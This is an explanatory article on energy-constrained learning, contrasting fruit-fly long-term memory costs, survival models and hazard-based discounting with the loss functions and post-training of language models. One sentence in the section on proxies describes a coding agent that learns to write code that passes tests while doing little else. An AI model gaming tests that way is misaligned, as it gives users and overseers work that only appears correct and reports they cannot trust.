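# Energy-constrained learning: the objectives of biological and artificial agents

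## Learning objectives and energy budgets

Energy-constrained learning is learning by an agent with a limited supply of energy, so the energy it uses to learn leaves less for everything else. Every animal learns under this constraint, but most artificial neural networks do not. These networks are programs whose behaviour depends on large numbers of adjustable connection strengths, called weights. Training them takes a lot of electricity, but the training procedure usually doesn't track how much. The subject draws on neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and machine learning, and is mostly about what each kind of learner optimises, if anything, and whether the answer changes when energy use is taken into account.

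### A hungry fly and a gradient step

A fruit fly that smells an odour and then gets a shock can store the association in either of two forms. Anaesthesia-resistant memory uses almost no energy but fades within about four days. Long-term memory lasts, but *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation* (Girard, Jiang and van Rossum, 2023) estimates that forming one such memory takes roughly 100 millijoules, perhaps a tenth of a well-fed fly's energy reserve. This energy comes directly out of the reserve, so a fly that uses too much starves sooner. Starving flies stop forming long-term memories after this kind of training. *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* (Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum, 2024) compares the fly's position to that of a person wondering whether to pay for an education, which is a good investment only for someone who lives long enough to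 use it and doesn't go bankrupt first. The comparison requires only that the fly's reserve affects which memory it forms, not that the fly deliberates.

A program trains a neural network by measuring its error on some examples, calculating how that error would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), and moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, Bengio (2012) writes this step as θ ← θ − αg, where θ is the weights, g is an estimate of the gradient and α is a small constant called the learning rate. He applies the same formula to brains as a hypothesis. The chips that carry out the step use electricity, which the data centre meters, but θ, α and g don't include the amount used, so the next step is calculated in the same way whether the last one used a joule or a megajoule.

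Like the network's learning rule, the fly's rule in Jiang and colleagues' model has no energy term. It changes each synapse (a connection between neurons) in proportion to the difference between the reward the fly got and the reward it expected. Unlike the network, the model also tracks an energy reserve, separately from the rule. Storing changes in long-term memory lowers the reserve, and a low reserve raises the fly's daily chance of death. Simulated flies live longer if the level of the reserve helps determine which kind of memory they form.

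### Terms

Five terms recur throughout the subject.

- The *objective function* is the quantity that a learning process makes large or small, either because someone built it to do so or because an observer can describe it that way. For a spam filter, it might be the share of messages that the filter sorts wrongly.
- The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which a learner's training examples come. For a language model, it is the mix of web pages, books and code from which the developer samples text.
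- *Cross-entropy loss* is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to what actually occurs. A model that gave the next word a probability of one quarter scores 2 bits on that word, and one that gave it a half scores 1 bit, which is better.
- *Reward* is a number that an agent receives after acting. A program-writing agent might get 1 when its code passes the tests and 0 when it fails.
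- *Discounting* means counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, ten units of food arriving in two days count as 8.1 units now.

Bengio writes the learner's objective as C(θ) = ∫ P(z) E(θ, z) dz, where z is an example, P(z) is the probability that the world produces it, and E(θ, z) is the loss on z with weights θ. So C is the expected loss on new examples. The learner never knows the distribution P, so it has to estimate C from the examples it meets.

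The only inputs to this formula are weights and examples, so the training loss doesn't account for the energy used in training. Two training runs that arrive at the same weights have the same loss, even if one used a hundred times as much electricity.

Developers do limit the size of the network and the length of the run, and they design for efficiency. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model from DeepSeek, describes an architecture that roughly halves the computation needed to read a long prompt, and a number format that nearly halves the storage for the main cache the model keeps while reading. The engineers chose both, and the network then learned within those choices. *Teleodynamic Learning* (ter Horst and Zambrano, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in similar terms, with a budget, a cap on parameters or a deadline stopping the process from outside while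 the learning algorithm proceeds as if resources were unlimited. The paper calls this incoherent, which seems too strong, because minimising loss within a budget that someone else has set is a coherent problem, though a different one from the fly's.

Discounting can arise from the risk of death. In most artificial systems a designer picks the discount factor by hand. Jiang and colleagues don't add one, but their simulated flies still discount the future because they can die. A fly with a constant chance *h* of dying each day has a (1 − h)^t chance of being alive after t days, so the effect of an event t days away on its expected lifespan is multiplied by that probability. At a daily risk of 0.1, an event ten days away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one; at 0.2, it has about 11%. A hungry fly faces a higher risk, so it should discount more steeply.

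### What selected it, what it learns from, what it pursues

Survival affects which animals leave descendants, whereas a loss drives learning within one network. The claim that animals try to survive while networks minimise a loss, though often made, therefore compares selection across generations with learning in an individual. At least three questions need separate answers for each learner.

A fly is the product of natural selection, which has no goal. Some heritable variants leave more descendants than others, and no part of the process represents a target or looks ahead. The statement that evolution maximises fitness (the expected contribution to later generations) describes an outcome, and not always accurately. Bengio adds that survival and reproduction depend on what other animals do, and those animals are changing too, so there is no static objective to write down. Energy still matters,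 because evolution eliminates organisms that chronically use more energy than they take in, as *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) notes. Developers select networks, and they do have goals when they keep some designs and trained versions and drop others.

The fly learns from the shock and the activity of the dopamine neurons that respond to it, while the network learns from the loss or the reward. Most studies of animal reinforcement learning (learning from reward and punishment) assume that animals maximise reward. Jiang and colleagues observe that this tacitly assumes reward improves fitness. Bengio suspects that brains combine at least two criteria, one for predicting sensory input and one for reward, with weightings that evolution may have fixed. This hypothesis makes the distinction between animals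 that seek rewards and networks that predict data less clear.

The trained fly avoids the odour. Laboratory shocks generally aren't lethal, so a fly that forms a long-term memory spends energy on escaping something that couldn't have killed it. In the wild, a comparable shock might have meant a predator. The shock is a proxy, a signal that stands in for what selection favoured, and in the laboratory avoiding it doesn't help the fly survive. A network can also learn to pursue a proxy. An agent rewarded for passing tests might learn to write working code, or it might learn to write code that passes the tests and does little else. If both get the same reward, we can't tell from the reward which it learned. It may not be useful to describe some trained systems, like the spam filter, as pursuing anything.

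Energy can be a factor at any of these levels without affecting the others. For example, a company that retires a model because it costs too much to run has selected on energy, even though the model's loss function included no energy term.

### How developers train language models now

The simple contrast has a second problem. "Networks fit a training distribution" covers only part of how current language models come about.

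The first stage, pretraining, does fit the description. The model learns to predict text by minimizing a cross-entropy loss. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this amounts to matching a distribution. If p is the distribution of the training text and π is the model's distribution, the loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to π (a measure of how poorly π approximates p) plus the entropy of the text. The entropy doesn't depend on the model's weights, so lowering the loss is the same as bringing π closer to p.

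The later stages of training are known together as post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes these stages for one family of models. Developers first fine-tune the base model on high-quality examples in one field, such as mathematics or coding. They then apply reinforcement learning, using reward models that score answers by that field's own criteria for success. Repeating this across fields produces a set of specialist models. A single model then learns from all of them by on-policy distillation, in which it produces its own answers and adjusts towards what the specialists would have found likely. The September report on V4.1-Flash still includes reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation in post-training. These reports cover only one developer, and other laboratories may work differently. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capability gains increasingly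 come from post-training, although more computing power for initial training also continues to help.

Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 or 1 is still, in a sense, distribution fitting, where the target is the model's own distribution over correct answers. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by one method with probability 0.2, correctly by another with probability 0.1, and gets it wrong the rest of the time. Discarding the wrong answers leaves a distribution with two thirds on the first method and one third on the second. The divergence from that distribution to the model's current one is −log 0.3, where 0.3 is the success rate, so reducing the divergence means succeeding more often. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the success rate itself instead of its logarithm, but on any single problem both objectives change the weights in the same direction.

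In reinforcement learning, the target consists of the model's own successes rather than a sample of the world's text, so it changes whenever the model does. Huang and colleagues argue that sampling noise over many updates can degrade such a target and narrow the range of answers, which can't happen to a fixed collection of documents. Chiel and colleagues write that artificial networks weight training examples by how often they occur, not by how relevant they are. This describes pretraining well but fits reinforcement learning poorly, because a rare answer can earn the full reward.

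Both animals and language models learn partly by prediction and partly by reward, but they differ in the role of energy. None of the objectives that Huang and colleagues list, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, includes a term for energy, although a developer could add one to the reward.

### Penalty, budget and reserve

Energy can enter an objective in three ways, which a delivery robot can illustrate. Under a *penalty*, the robot earns points for parcels and loses some for each kilojoule it uses, so enough parcels can justify any amount of energy use. Under a *budget*, it delivers as many parcels as it can with a fixed number of kilojoules for the day. With a *reserve*, it has a battery that its movements drain and its successful deliveries recharge. Its past energy use then limits what it can do next, and a flat battery stops it for good. The fly has a reserve, and ter Horst and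 Zambrano want learning systems to have one too. They stress that neither a penalty nor a budget gives the system a resource that it generates and depletes itself. Their "energy" is an internal score that correct predictions raise, not a count of joules. They tested the idea on small standard datasets, such as measurements of iris flowers, so their results provide little evidence about large networks. Some artificial agents do stop when their energy runs out, mostly in simulation.

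### What the power figures can and can't tell us

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which Girard and colleagues give as 20% of the body's consumption at rest. The percentage is based on oxygen use. According to the review *Synapses*, an adult at rest uses about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute, and the brain uses about 49 of those, though it makes up only 2% of the body's weight. Hard thinking barely changes the total. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's ongoing activity, reports that changes in brain activity often raise consumption by less than 5% of the baseline, or about one watt.

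Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which projects about 950 by 2030. These totals include everything data centres do, not only AI. World consumption in 2025 was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of it. Averaged over the year, 485 terawatt-hours is a constant draw of about 55 gigawatts, which is about the power used by 2.8 billion human brains.

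Comparing the power use of brains and computers doesn't show what a learner optimises, because an objective determines which outcomes count as better, while power is only the rate of energy use. Chiel and colleagues note that the brain uses over a million times less power than the largest supercomputer, and they reasonably use the comparison to argue for hardware modelled on nervous systems. But the ranking depends on what one measures, since a fly uses millions of times more energy than a solid-state drive to store a single bit. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has lately fallen at least tenfold each year, and such a reduction can come entirely from better chips, without changing any training loss.

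A simulated agent's objective can depend on an energy budget that is unrelated to the power its computer uses. Jiang and colleagues simulated 10,000 flies whose objective was to live as long as possible on a reserve of about one joule each. The simulated flies would face the same choice about what to remember whether the computer drew ten watts or ten thousand.

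## What learning costs an animal

In a simulation, the programmer sets how much energy a long-term memory uses. The evidence that long-term memory uses energy in real animals comes mostly from experiments on fruit flies. Most of these experiments measured how long trained flies survived or how much they ate, and the energy use is inferred from those measurements.

### Two ways to store the same lesson

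A fly can form two kinds of lasting memory, and the training schedule largely determines which. In each training cycle, the experimenter pairs an odour with shocks. A single cycle, or several in immediate succession, produces anaesthesia-resistant memory, which needs less energy. Several cycles separated by rests, usually of 15 to 30 minutes according to the biologist Frederic Mery, produce long-term memory. Long-term memory also requires the fly to make new proteins, so a drug that blocks protein synthesis prevents it but has little effect on anaesthesia-resistant memory. Researchers can vary only the rests between cycles, and so compare the two kinds of memory in flies that received the same odours and shocks.

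*To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory* (Plaçais and Preat, 2013) described how the fly's brain switches between anaesthesia-resistant and long-term memory. Two pairs of dopamine neurons connect to the mushroom body, where the fly stores odour memories. During the rests between training sessions, the activity of these neurons rises and falls in slow waves, which suppress the anaesthesia-resistant pathway and allow long-term memory to form.

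### Trained flies without food or water

Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, trained flies to associate an odour with a mechanical shock and then exposed them to extreme stress. According to Girard and colleagues, flies that had formed long-term memories died about 4.5 hours sooner than controls, and their lifespan was about 20% shorter after allowing for the separate effects of the odour and the shock. Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, also give the 20% figure, but van Rossum co-wrote the Girard paper too, so the two aren't independent readings of the data. Inducing anaesthesia-resistant memory had no detectable effect on survival. Those flies were also trained, so training alone can't easily explain the early deaths.

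It's less clear what the flies died of. Later papers usually describe them as starved, but a news report by Alzforum, a website about Alzheimer's research, says they were deprived of both food and water. Mery and Kawecki write of lower resistance to desiccation, or drying out. A fly that dies of thirst may still have energy in reserve. Forming a long-term memory evidently leaves a fly less able to survive hardship, but attributing its earlier death to a lack of energy requires a further assumption.

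Results from other insects are mixed. Watrobska (2026) cites a study in which honeybees survived less well after the same kind of spaced training, and another that found no trade-off between investment in learning and reproductive success in bumblebees. In fruit flies, this kind of training was also associated with changes in egg-laying.

### Starving flies form a different memory

Plaçais and Preat gave flies only water for 21 hours before training them with rests between cycles. They then kept the flies without food for another 24 hours and tested them. The flies still avoided the odour, so the test alone couldn't show which kind of memory they had.

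Among fed flies, two mutant strains that can't form normal long-term memories remembered much less than normal flies. Among starved flies, the mutants did as well as normal flies, which suggests that the normal flies weren't using long-term memory either. Drug experiments supported this. Blocking protein synthesis impaired memory in fed flies but not in starved ones, while a drug that impairs anaesthesia-resistant memory affected only the starved flies. Feeding starved flies sugar just before training restored their long-term memory.

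Starved flies probably have enough energy to form long-term memories. The slow waves in their dopamine neurons were much weaker than in fed flies. Plaçais and Preat bred flies in which heat activates these neurons, and warmed the flies to 31°C for a minute after each training cycle. The starved flies then formed long-term memories.

Without food or water after training, flies whose dopamine neurons responded to the heat survived for about 30% less time than trained flies whose neurons didn't. There were 36 flies in each group. Heat without training made no difference. Activating the neurons while presenting odours and shocks separately, a procedure from which flies form no memory, had no significant effect either. This is probably the best evidence that the memory itself shortens life, although the groups were small and the flies again went without water as well as food.

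The effect of hunger also depends on how long it lasts. National Geographic's *Starving flies must shut down memories or die* describes experiments by Yukinori Hirano in Tokyo, who found that fasting for less than 16 hours improves long-term memory and that longer fasting shuts it down. The improved memory forms after one round of training, fades sooner than the usual kind and depends partly on different molecules and neurons. So a mildly hungry fly may be able to form a third kind of memory, somewhere between the low-energy kind and the usual long-term kind.

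A fly has to be hungry to form a long-term memory of an odour paired with sugar, and a single training cycle is then enough. The sugar must contain calories, since a sweet taste without them leaves only a short-term memory. Plaçais and Preat suggest that a starving fly can form this memory because the meal that comes with it provides far more energy than the memory uses, whereas a shock provides none.

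Hunger changes the brain's fuel as well. Silva, Mantha and colleagues (2022), in *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory*, found that neurons in a starved fly's memory centre take in ketone bodies, an alternative to glucose, which lets the fly keep forming unpleasant memories. It can therefore still learn to avoid a danger while using less energy.

### Eating more after learning

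Placais, De Tredern and colleagues (2017) found in *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body is a trigger* that flies double their sugar intake early in the formation of a long-term memory, as might be expected if forming one uses energy. By imaging individual cells, they also saw energy use rise at the same time in the neurons of the mushroom body, and the memory didn't form without this rise. This is more direct evidence than survival times because it comes from the neurons themselves.

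The sugar intake may be a poor measure of the energy that learning uses, though. ESPCI Paris' *When learning makes the Brain Hungry* (2026) summarises a study by Francés and colleagues in which learning briefly alters how the fly's brain senses the body's energy level. The resulting hunger isn't a response to the body's actual needs and seems to help store the memory. If this hunger causes the extra feeding, the amount a fly eats needn't match the energy used for the memory.

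### Hungry mice see less precisely

Some evidence suggests that mammals also economise on lasting changes. Girard and colleagues cite experiments in which a low energy supply stopped the late phase of long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses, but left the early phase intact. But the most detailed study of a mammalian brain during food scarcity is about vision.

Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, restricted the food of male mice for two to three weeks, until they had lost 15% of their body weight. They let the mice eat their fill before each recording, so that the results reflected long-term scarcity and not an empty stomach. They recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the awake mice watched a film of natural scenes.

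In the underfed mice, excitatory currents (flows of ions that push a neuron towards firing) were 29% smaller than in well-fed mice. After each current, the cell has to pump sodium ions back out, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three ions. A 29% smaller current therefore needs 29% less ATP. The researchers calculated this reduction from the currents and used a fluorescent ATP sensor to confirm that cells in the underfed mice were using ATP more slowly. The 29% applies only to these currents, not to the brain's total energy use.

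The currents shrank because each AMPA receptor, a channel that opens when a neighbouring neuron releases the chemical glutamate, conducted 37% less. The neurons still fired about as often as before because two other changes compensated. Their electrical resistance rose by 22%, so a given current changed their voltage more, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the level at which they fire.

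These changes also amplified random fluctuations in voltage. Neurons in this part of the cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle. In the underfed mice, weak responses to other angles were more likely to make a neuron fire, and the range of angles it responded to widened by 32%.

Underfeeding had a modest effect on behaviour. The mice had to swim towards stripes at one angle and away from stripes at another to find a hidden platform. The underfed mice did worse when the angles differed by 7.5 degrees, but not measurably worse at 10 degrees or at 5. Both groups had learned the task equally well beforehand, so the experiment shows that the brain saves energy on perception when food is short, but provides little evidence about how much energy learning takes.

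The signal for the change seems to be leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the body's fat. Even after a large meal, the underfed mice had low leptin and their neurons' responses stayed imprecise. Ten days of extra leptin restored the precision. The visual cortex's energy use therefore appears to depend on leptin, and a shortage of fuel alone doesn't seem to explain the imprecision.

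All those mice were male. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024) repeated the restriction in females and found no statistically significant change in any of the three main measures.

| Change under food restriction | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Leptin in the blood | −72% | −28% |
| Rate of ATP use in visual cortex | −24% | −12% |
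| Selectivity for angle | −27% | −13% |

The females' changes all go in the same direction as the males', but are about half as large for the two brain measures. With 7 to 12 females per group for those measures, the study could easily have missed an effect of that size, and Padamsey and colleagues say they can't rule out a smaller effect in females. The females also needed a harsher cut in food than the males to lose the same weight, and they kept more of their leptin, which fits the hormone's role in males. Female mice may still economise in this way, but they seem to do it less than males.

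### How much energy does a memory take?

Girard and colleagues derived their figure of about 100 millijoules for a fly's long-term memory in two ways. The first is based on the extra sugar that trained flies ate. They took in about 42 millijoules more than controls, though the standard deviation was 160 millijoules, almost four times the difference. If flies convert 43% of their food energy into ATP, the memory used about 20 millijoules of ATP.

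The second method converts the lost hours of life into energy. A fly that isn't starving uses about 7 microwatts, so 4.5 hours of life corresponds to about 110 millijoules, give or take 100. This assumes that the fly uses up a fixed store of energy at a constant rate and dies when it runs out. But metabolism slows when food is short, by about 30% in one experiment with a restricted diet, which would lower the estimate to about 80 millijoules.

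The element of chance in a fly's death pushes the estimate back up. Suppose that forming the memory drains the reserve by as much as Δt hours of starvation would. Let h₀ be the hazard, or chance of dying per hour, at the start of starvation, and let l be the average survival time without learning. For a small Δt, learning then shortens the average life by about

Δt(1 − h₀l).

If flies with full reserves never die, h₀ is zero and they lose all of Δt. If the hazard doesn't depend on the reserve, h₀l equals 1 and they lose no time, however much energy the memory took. Real flies are probably somewhere in between, so the hours they lose understate the energy they used.

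Girard and colleagues find it encouraging that the two methods give comparable results. The agreement is loose, since one gives 20 to 40 millijoules and the other about 100, and both have wide margins of error. The lifetime method also assumes that the flies ran out of energy, which is doubtful for flies without water.

The often-quoted figure of 10 millijoules per bit also depends on how many bits the fly is assumed to store. A fly has to store at least one bit, whether to avoid the odour, and might store a few more about how bad the shock was or where it happened. Girard and colleagues assume ten bits. If the fly stored only one, the figure would be 100 millijoules per bit, so the estimate of total energy is more reliable than the estimate per bit.

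In *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, Karbowski (2019) added up the energy used by the molecular processes that change a single synapse in a rat's brain. He estimates that plasticity uses between 340,000 and 940,000 ATP molecules per minute at each synapse, about 4% to 11% of the 8.4 million used by ordinary fast excitatory transmission. He concludes that plasticity uses little energy.

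Nearly all of that is phosphorylation, which activates proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them, at a cost of one ATP each time. Karbowski writes the rate as

N[(1 − x)rM + xr\*M\*],

where N is the number of proteins in the synapse's receiving structure and x is the share that are highly active. Resting proteins have M sites that each gain a phosphate r times a minute, and r\* and M\* are the same quantities for active ones. With 10,000 proteins, a tenth of them active, and one active site per protein working 300 times a minute, the active proteins use 300,000 ATP a minute. The resting ones add only about 7,000. By comparison, making new proteins takes about 3,700, and moving receptors along the membrane about 8,200.

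The result depends heavily on the figure of 300, which Karbowski took from the middle of the range measured for one protein because there were almost no data for the others. If every protein were active at every site, plasticity would use nearly twice as much energy as transmission. His range of 4% to 11% is best read as the result of plausible settings, and the true figure could lie outside it.

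The rat and fly estimates aren't in direct conflict. Karbowski's is a share of a continuous rate in an active rat cortex, while the fly figure is a one-off cost to a whole insect. But there is still a huge gap when both are in joules. Using Karbowski's work, Girard and colleagues calculate that an hour of increased phosphorylation in one synapse takes about 9 picojoules. For a thousand synapses that makes 9 nanojoules, and 100 millijoules is about ten million times more. (They describe the gap as three orders of magnitude, but their own numbers make it seven.)

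The two approaches also lead to different conclusions about which kind of memory takes more energy. In flies, durable memory that requires new proteins takes more. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* (Karbowski, 2021) gives a rough estimate that the late, consolidating phase of plasticity uses much less energy than the early phase. If that holds for flies, protein synthesis can't be the reason their long-term memories take so much energy. *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* (van Rossum and Pache, 2024) acknowledges that nobody knows which process uses most of the energy.

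### Why a small share can still matter

For a starving animal, it is more useful to compare the energy used for learning with the energy it has left than with the energy used for transmission, as Karbowski's percentage does. At 7 microwatts, 100 millijoules keeps a fly alive for about four hours. A fly with food can replace that energy with roughly six micrograms of sugar, but one without food loses the four hours, which is a tenth of its remaining life if it has 40 hours left and half if it has eight. Learning can therefore be disastrous for a starving fly even if it takes only a small part of the energy the brain uses over a lifetime.

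This explains why using 100 millijoules would matter, but not why forming a memory should take that much energy. If phosphorylation in a thousand synapses were the only use of energy, forming a long-term memory would shorten a fly's life by about a thousandth of a second, which no survival experiment could detect. Unless fly synapses use vastly more energy than rat synapses, either something else must use most of the energy or the survival experiments must be detecting something besides energy use.

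Girard and colleagues suggest that the brain might use the energy for replay, repeating activity from the training while it consolidates the memory. They also suggest that training might change the fly's behaviour or physiology in ways that the control groups didn't fully correct for. The 2013 controls are evidence against stress from the shocks as the explanation, but they don't rule out changes that happen only when the fly learns, such as moving more afterwards.

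In 2023, Girard and colleagues knew of no direct measurement of a fly's metabolic rate after learning. They propose measuring it by calorimetry, which records the heat an animal gives off, and varying how much the fly has to learn. If learning two associations takes twice as much energy as learning one, the synapses are probably responsible, and the energy needed to learn anything complicated would rise quickly. Van Rossum and Pache find that an artificial network needs at least 100 million synaptic updates to learn to recognise handwritten digits with 95% accuracy. For this reason, van Rossum and Pache, like Li and van Rossum, have looked for learning rules that use less energy.

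## When learning pays for a hungry animal

Even with an energy-saving learning rule, a starving animal may be better off not forming a lasting memory. Jiang and colleagues modelled when such a memory is worth the energy it takes. Their simulated fly meets the same odour every day and may die each time it approaches. Its objective is to live as long as possible. In the model, it can learn to avoid the odour through anaesthesia-resistant memory, which uses no energy, or long-term memory, which never fades.

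### Hazard and expected lifetime

The hazard h(t) is the probability that a fly alive on day t dies before the next day. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the fly is still alive on day t. To get there it has to survive every earlier day, so

S(t) = [1 − h(0)] × [1 − h(1)] × … × [1 − h(t − 1)].

The mean lifetime is the sum of S(t) over all days, minus 1 for day 0. If the hazard h is constant, this equals 1/h − 1, so a fly with a one-in-ten chance of dying each day lives nine days on average.

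Hazard functions come from life insurance, and Jiang and colleagues know of no earlier use of them in reinforcement learning. But the objective used for flies, maximising expected survival time, also appears in medical research that uses reinforcement learning, according to *Beyond Average Value Function in Precision Medicine* (2025).

The simulated fly faces two hazards. The first is starvation. Jiang and colleagues found no experiment that measured how a fly's risk of death depends on its energy reserve M, so they assumed a curve:

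h_M = exp(−3.9M).

The reserve M runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). A full reserve gives a daily hazard of 0.020, chosen to match the roughly 50-day lifespan of well-fed flies. An empty reserve gives a hazard of 1, which means certain death that day.

The second hazard, h_s, comes from the odour, and only when the fly approaches it. Since the fly has to survive both, the total is

h = 1 − (1 − h_s)(1 − h_M).

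Nobody knows how the energy a long-term memory requires depends on the amount learned, so there are two versions of the energy requirement. In one, the fly uses 0.27 of a full reserve per unit of change in its synaptic weights. In the other, it uses 0.1 of a full reserve for every learning event, however small the change.

In the doctoral thesis *Energy Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) explains where a figure like 0.27 comes from. Jiang calculated how much smaller a starving fly's initial reserve would have to be to shorten its life by four hours, roughly the loss in Mery and Kawecki's experiment. The result was 0.27 for males and 0.21 for females. The thesis simulations use the lower figure, and the published paper uses the higher one.

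### The same lesson on a full and a half-full reserve

Suppose one lesson changes the weights by 0.5. At 0.27 of a full reserve per unit of change, the lesson uses 0.135. A fly with a reserve of M = 0.5 drops to 0.365, and its daily starvation hazard rises from about 0.142 to 0.241. A fly with M = 1 drops to 0.865, and its hazard rises from about 0.020 to 0.034. The same lesson adds about seven times as much hazard for the hungrier fly.

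However, if there were no dangerous odour, the lesson would shorten the full fly's expected life by about 20 days and the hungrier, half-full fly's by about three, because the full fly had many more days to lose. To judge whether the lesson benefits the fly, we also have to include the danger that it removes.

Say the odour has a hazard of 0.2. An untrained fly approaches it half the time, a fly with anaesthesia-resistant memory approaches it 30% of the time, and a fly with long-term memory never approaches it after the first lesson. If nothing else changes the reserve, the model's formulas give these mean lifetimes:

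| Reserve before the lesson | No learning | Anaesthesia-resistant memory | Long-term memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (M = 1) | 7.5 days | 11.7 days | 28.2 days |
| Half full (M = 0.5) | 3.4 days | 4.2 days | 3.2 days |

For the half-full fly, long-term memory removes an average stimulus hazard of 0.1 a day and adds a starvation hazard of almost 0.1, so it is slightly worse than learning nothing. For the full fly, it removes the same stimulus hazard and adds a starvation hazard of only 0.014.

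### What happened in the simulations

Real learning takes more than one training session, so Jiang and colleagues modelled it day by day. With a stimulus hazard of 0.2 and an initial reserve of 0.5, simulated flies that used only anaesthesia-resistant memory lived for 5.6 days on average. Those that used only long-term memory lived for 4.4 days if the energy used was proportional to the weight change, and 2.4 days if it was fixed per event.

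Anaesthesia-resistant memory did better even though it keeps only about a third of its strength from one day to the next, so flies relying on it never avoided the odour more than 70% of the time. Flies with long-term memory avoided it almost perfectly after about four days. When the energy used was proportional to the size of each correction, only their first few lessons used much energy, because the corrections shrank as they learned. When a tiny correction used as much energy as a large one, these flies soon ran out of energy.

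The reported lifetimes seem too long for the published formulas. A fly that keeps a reserve of 0.5 and avoids the odour 70% of the time should live about 4.2 days, as in the table, rather than the reported 5.6. The ranking in the table is the same as the reported one, so I would trust the order of the results more than the number of days.

The best pathway also depends on the energy reserve. Anaesthesia-resistant memory is always better than not learning, because it uses no energy. Under the proportional cost, long-term memory is better still when the reserve is above a threshold, which is lower for more dangerous odours. Under the fixed cost, flies that always use long-term memory never live longer than flies that learn nothing.

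In all these runs, the flies don't eat, and they use energy only for learning. Jiang and colleagues also ran versions with a fixed daily gain or loss of energy. Flies that lost a lot of energy each day were going to starve anyway, and long-term memory made them starve sooner. Flies that gained energy each day lived longer with long-term memory than with the alternative. A fly's best choice therefore depends on whether its reserve is rising or falling, as well as on how full it is.

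### Switching between the two memories

A fly needn't use the same kind of memory all its life. Jiang and colleagues derived an approximate formula for when each is better, but doubted that a fly could calculate it, because it requires an estimate of the fly's own life expectancy. They looked for a simpler rule using only quantities available to the fly, and settled on forming a long-term memory when

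c_M M + c_R ΔR > 1.

Here ΔR is the size of the reward prediction error, the difference between the punishment the fly received and the one it expected. The constants c_M and c_R weight the reserve and the error. Flies lived longest when c_M was about 1.01 and c_R about 1.76.

In the model, the punishment numerically equals the stimulus hazard. A fly that meets a hazard of 0.2 for the first time, expecting nothing, has an error of 0.2 and forms a long-term memory if its reserve is above 0.64. For a hazard of 0.05, the reserve must be above 0.90. If the punishment is exactly what the fly expected, the reserve must be above 0.99, so the fly almost never forms a long-term memory.

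Flies that follow this rule outlive flies restricted to either pathway because they use long-term memory only when they have enough energy in reserve and a lot to learn. If the rule depended only on the reserve, a well-fed fly would keep using energy to make small corrections late in learning. In the simulations in Jiang's thesis, flies that also took the error into account used long-term memory much less but avoided the odour about as well.

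The exact form of the rule doesn't seem to matter much. One pair of constants worked almost as well across different stimulus hazards as constants tuned to each hazard. After tuning, requiring both the reserve and the error to be high worked equally well, and so did requiring only one of them to be high.

However, a large prediction error is a poor guide when the danger is rare. A fly that seldom meets the dangerous odour is surprised each time, so it spends energy on a lasting memory that it will rarely use, or never use if the danger does not return. Jiang found that when the danger occurred on fewer than about a fifth of days, flies restricted to anaesthesia-resistant memory could outlive those that switched. The published paper reports that switching helped across the whole range of probabilities, but the only stimulus hazard tested was 0.1, and the rule had been retuned.

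### Why the future counts for less

The simulated flies' discounting of the future follows from the formula for mean lifetime.

Suppose a fly has a constant daily hazard h and faces one extra danger, with a probability k of killing it, on day τ. The extra danger doesn't affect its chance of reaching day τ, but it multiplies the chance of being alive on every later day by 1 − k. Summing over those days gives the expected loss of life:

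k × (1 − h)^τ × (1/h − 1).

The first term is the size of the danger, the second is the chance that the fly lives long enough to face it, and the third is the number of days it could otherwise expect to have left. Only the second depends on when the danger comes. It shrinks by the same proportion for each day the danger is delayed, so it is equivalent to a daily discount factor of 1 − h.

A fly at higher risk also has a shorter expected life, so an immediate danger reduces it by fewer days. With k = 0.05, the reduction is 0.45 days if h is 0.1 and 0.20 days if h is 0.2.

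If starvation is the only constant hazard, the discount factor is about 0.98 a day for a full fly and 0.86 for a half-full one. The weight of a future event halves with every 34 days of delay for the full fly and every four and a half days for the half-full one. Forming a long-term memory lowers the fly's energy reserve, so the fly discounts more steeply and the days when the memory would be useful count for less. A discount factor that a designer fixes in advance can't reproduce this effect.

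The same reasoning suggests that old flies should invest less in long-term memory than young ones. Jiang and colleagues expect this, although they left ageing out of the model.

### A learner that only predicts

A fly whose only objective was to minimise its prediction error would form long-term memories even when close to starvation. Its energy reserve wouldn't affect the objective, so it would have no reason to save energy by using a memory that fades and makes its predictions worse. In the simulations with a half-full reserve, flies restricted to long-term memory died sooner than flies that used the fading memory, which needs no energy.

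It would also have no reason to avoid the odour. If it approached every day and correctly expected the danger, it would have no error left to reduce. With a stimulus hazard of 0.2 and a reserve of 0.5, such a fly would live for 2.2 days on average, less than a fly that learned nothing and approached half the time. The simulated flies avoid the odour because punishment weakens their tendency to approach, which is separate from predicting the punishment. Cross-entropy loss has the same limitation, since an accurate forecast of a bad outcome scores as well as an equally accurate forecast of a good one.

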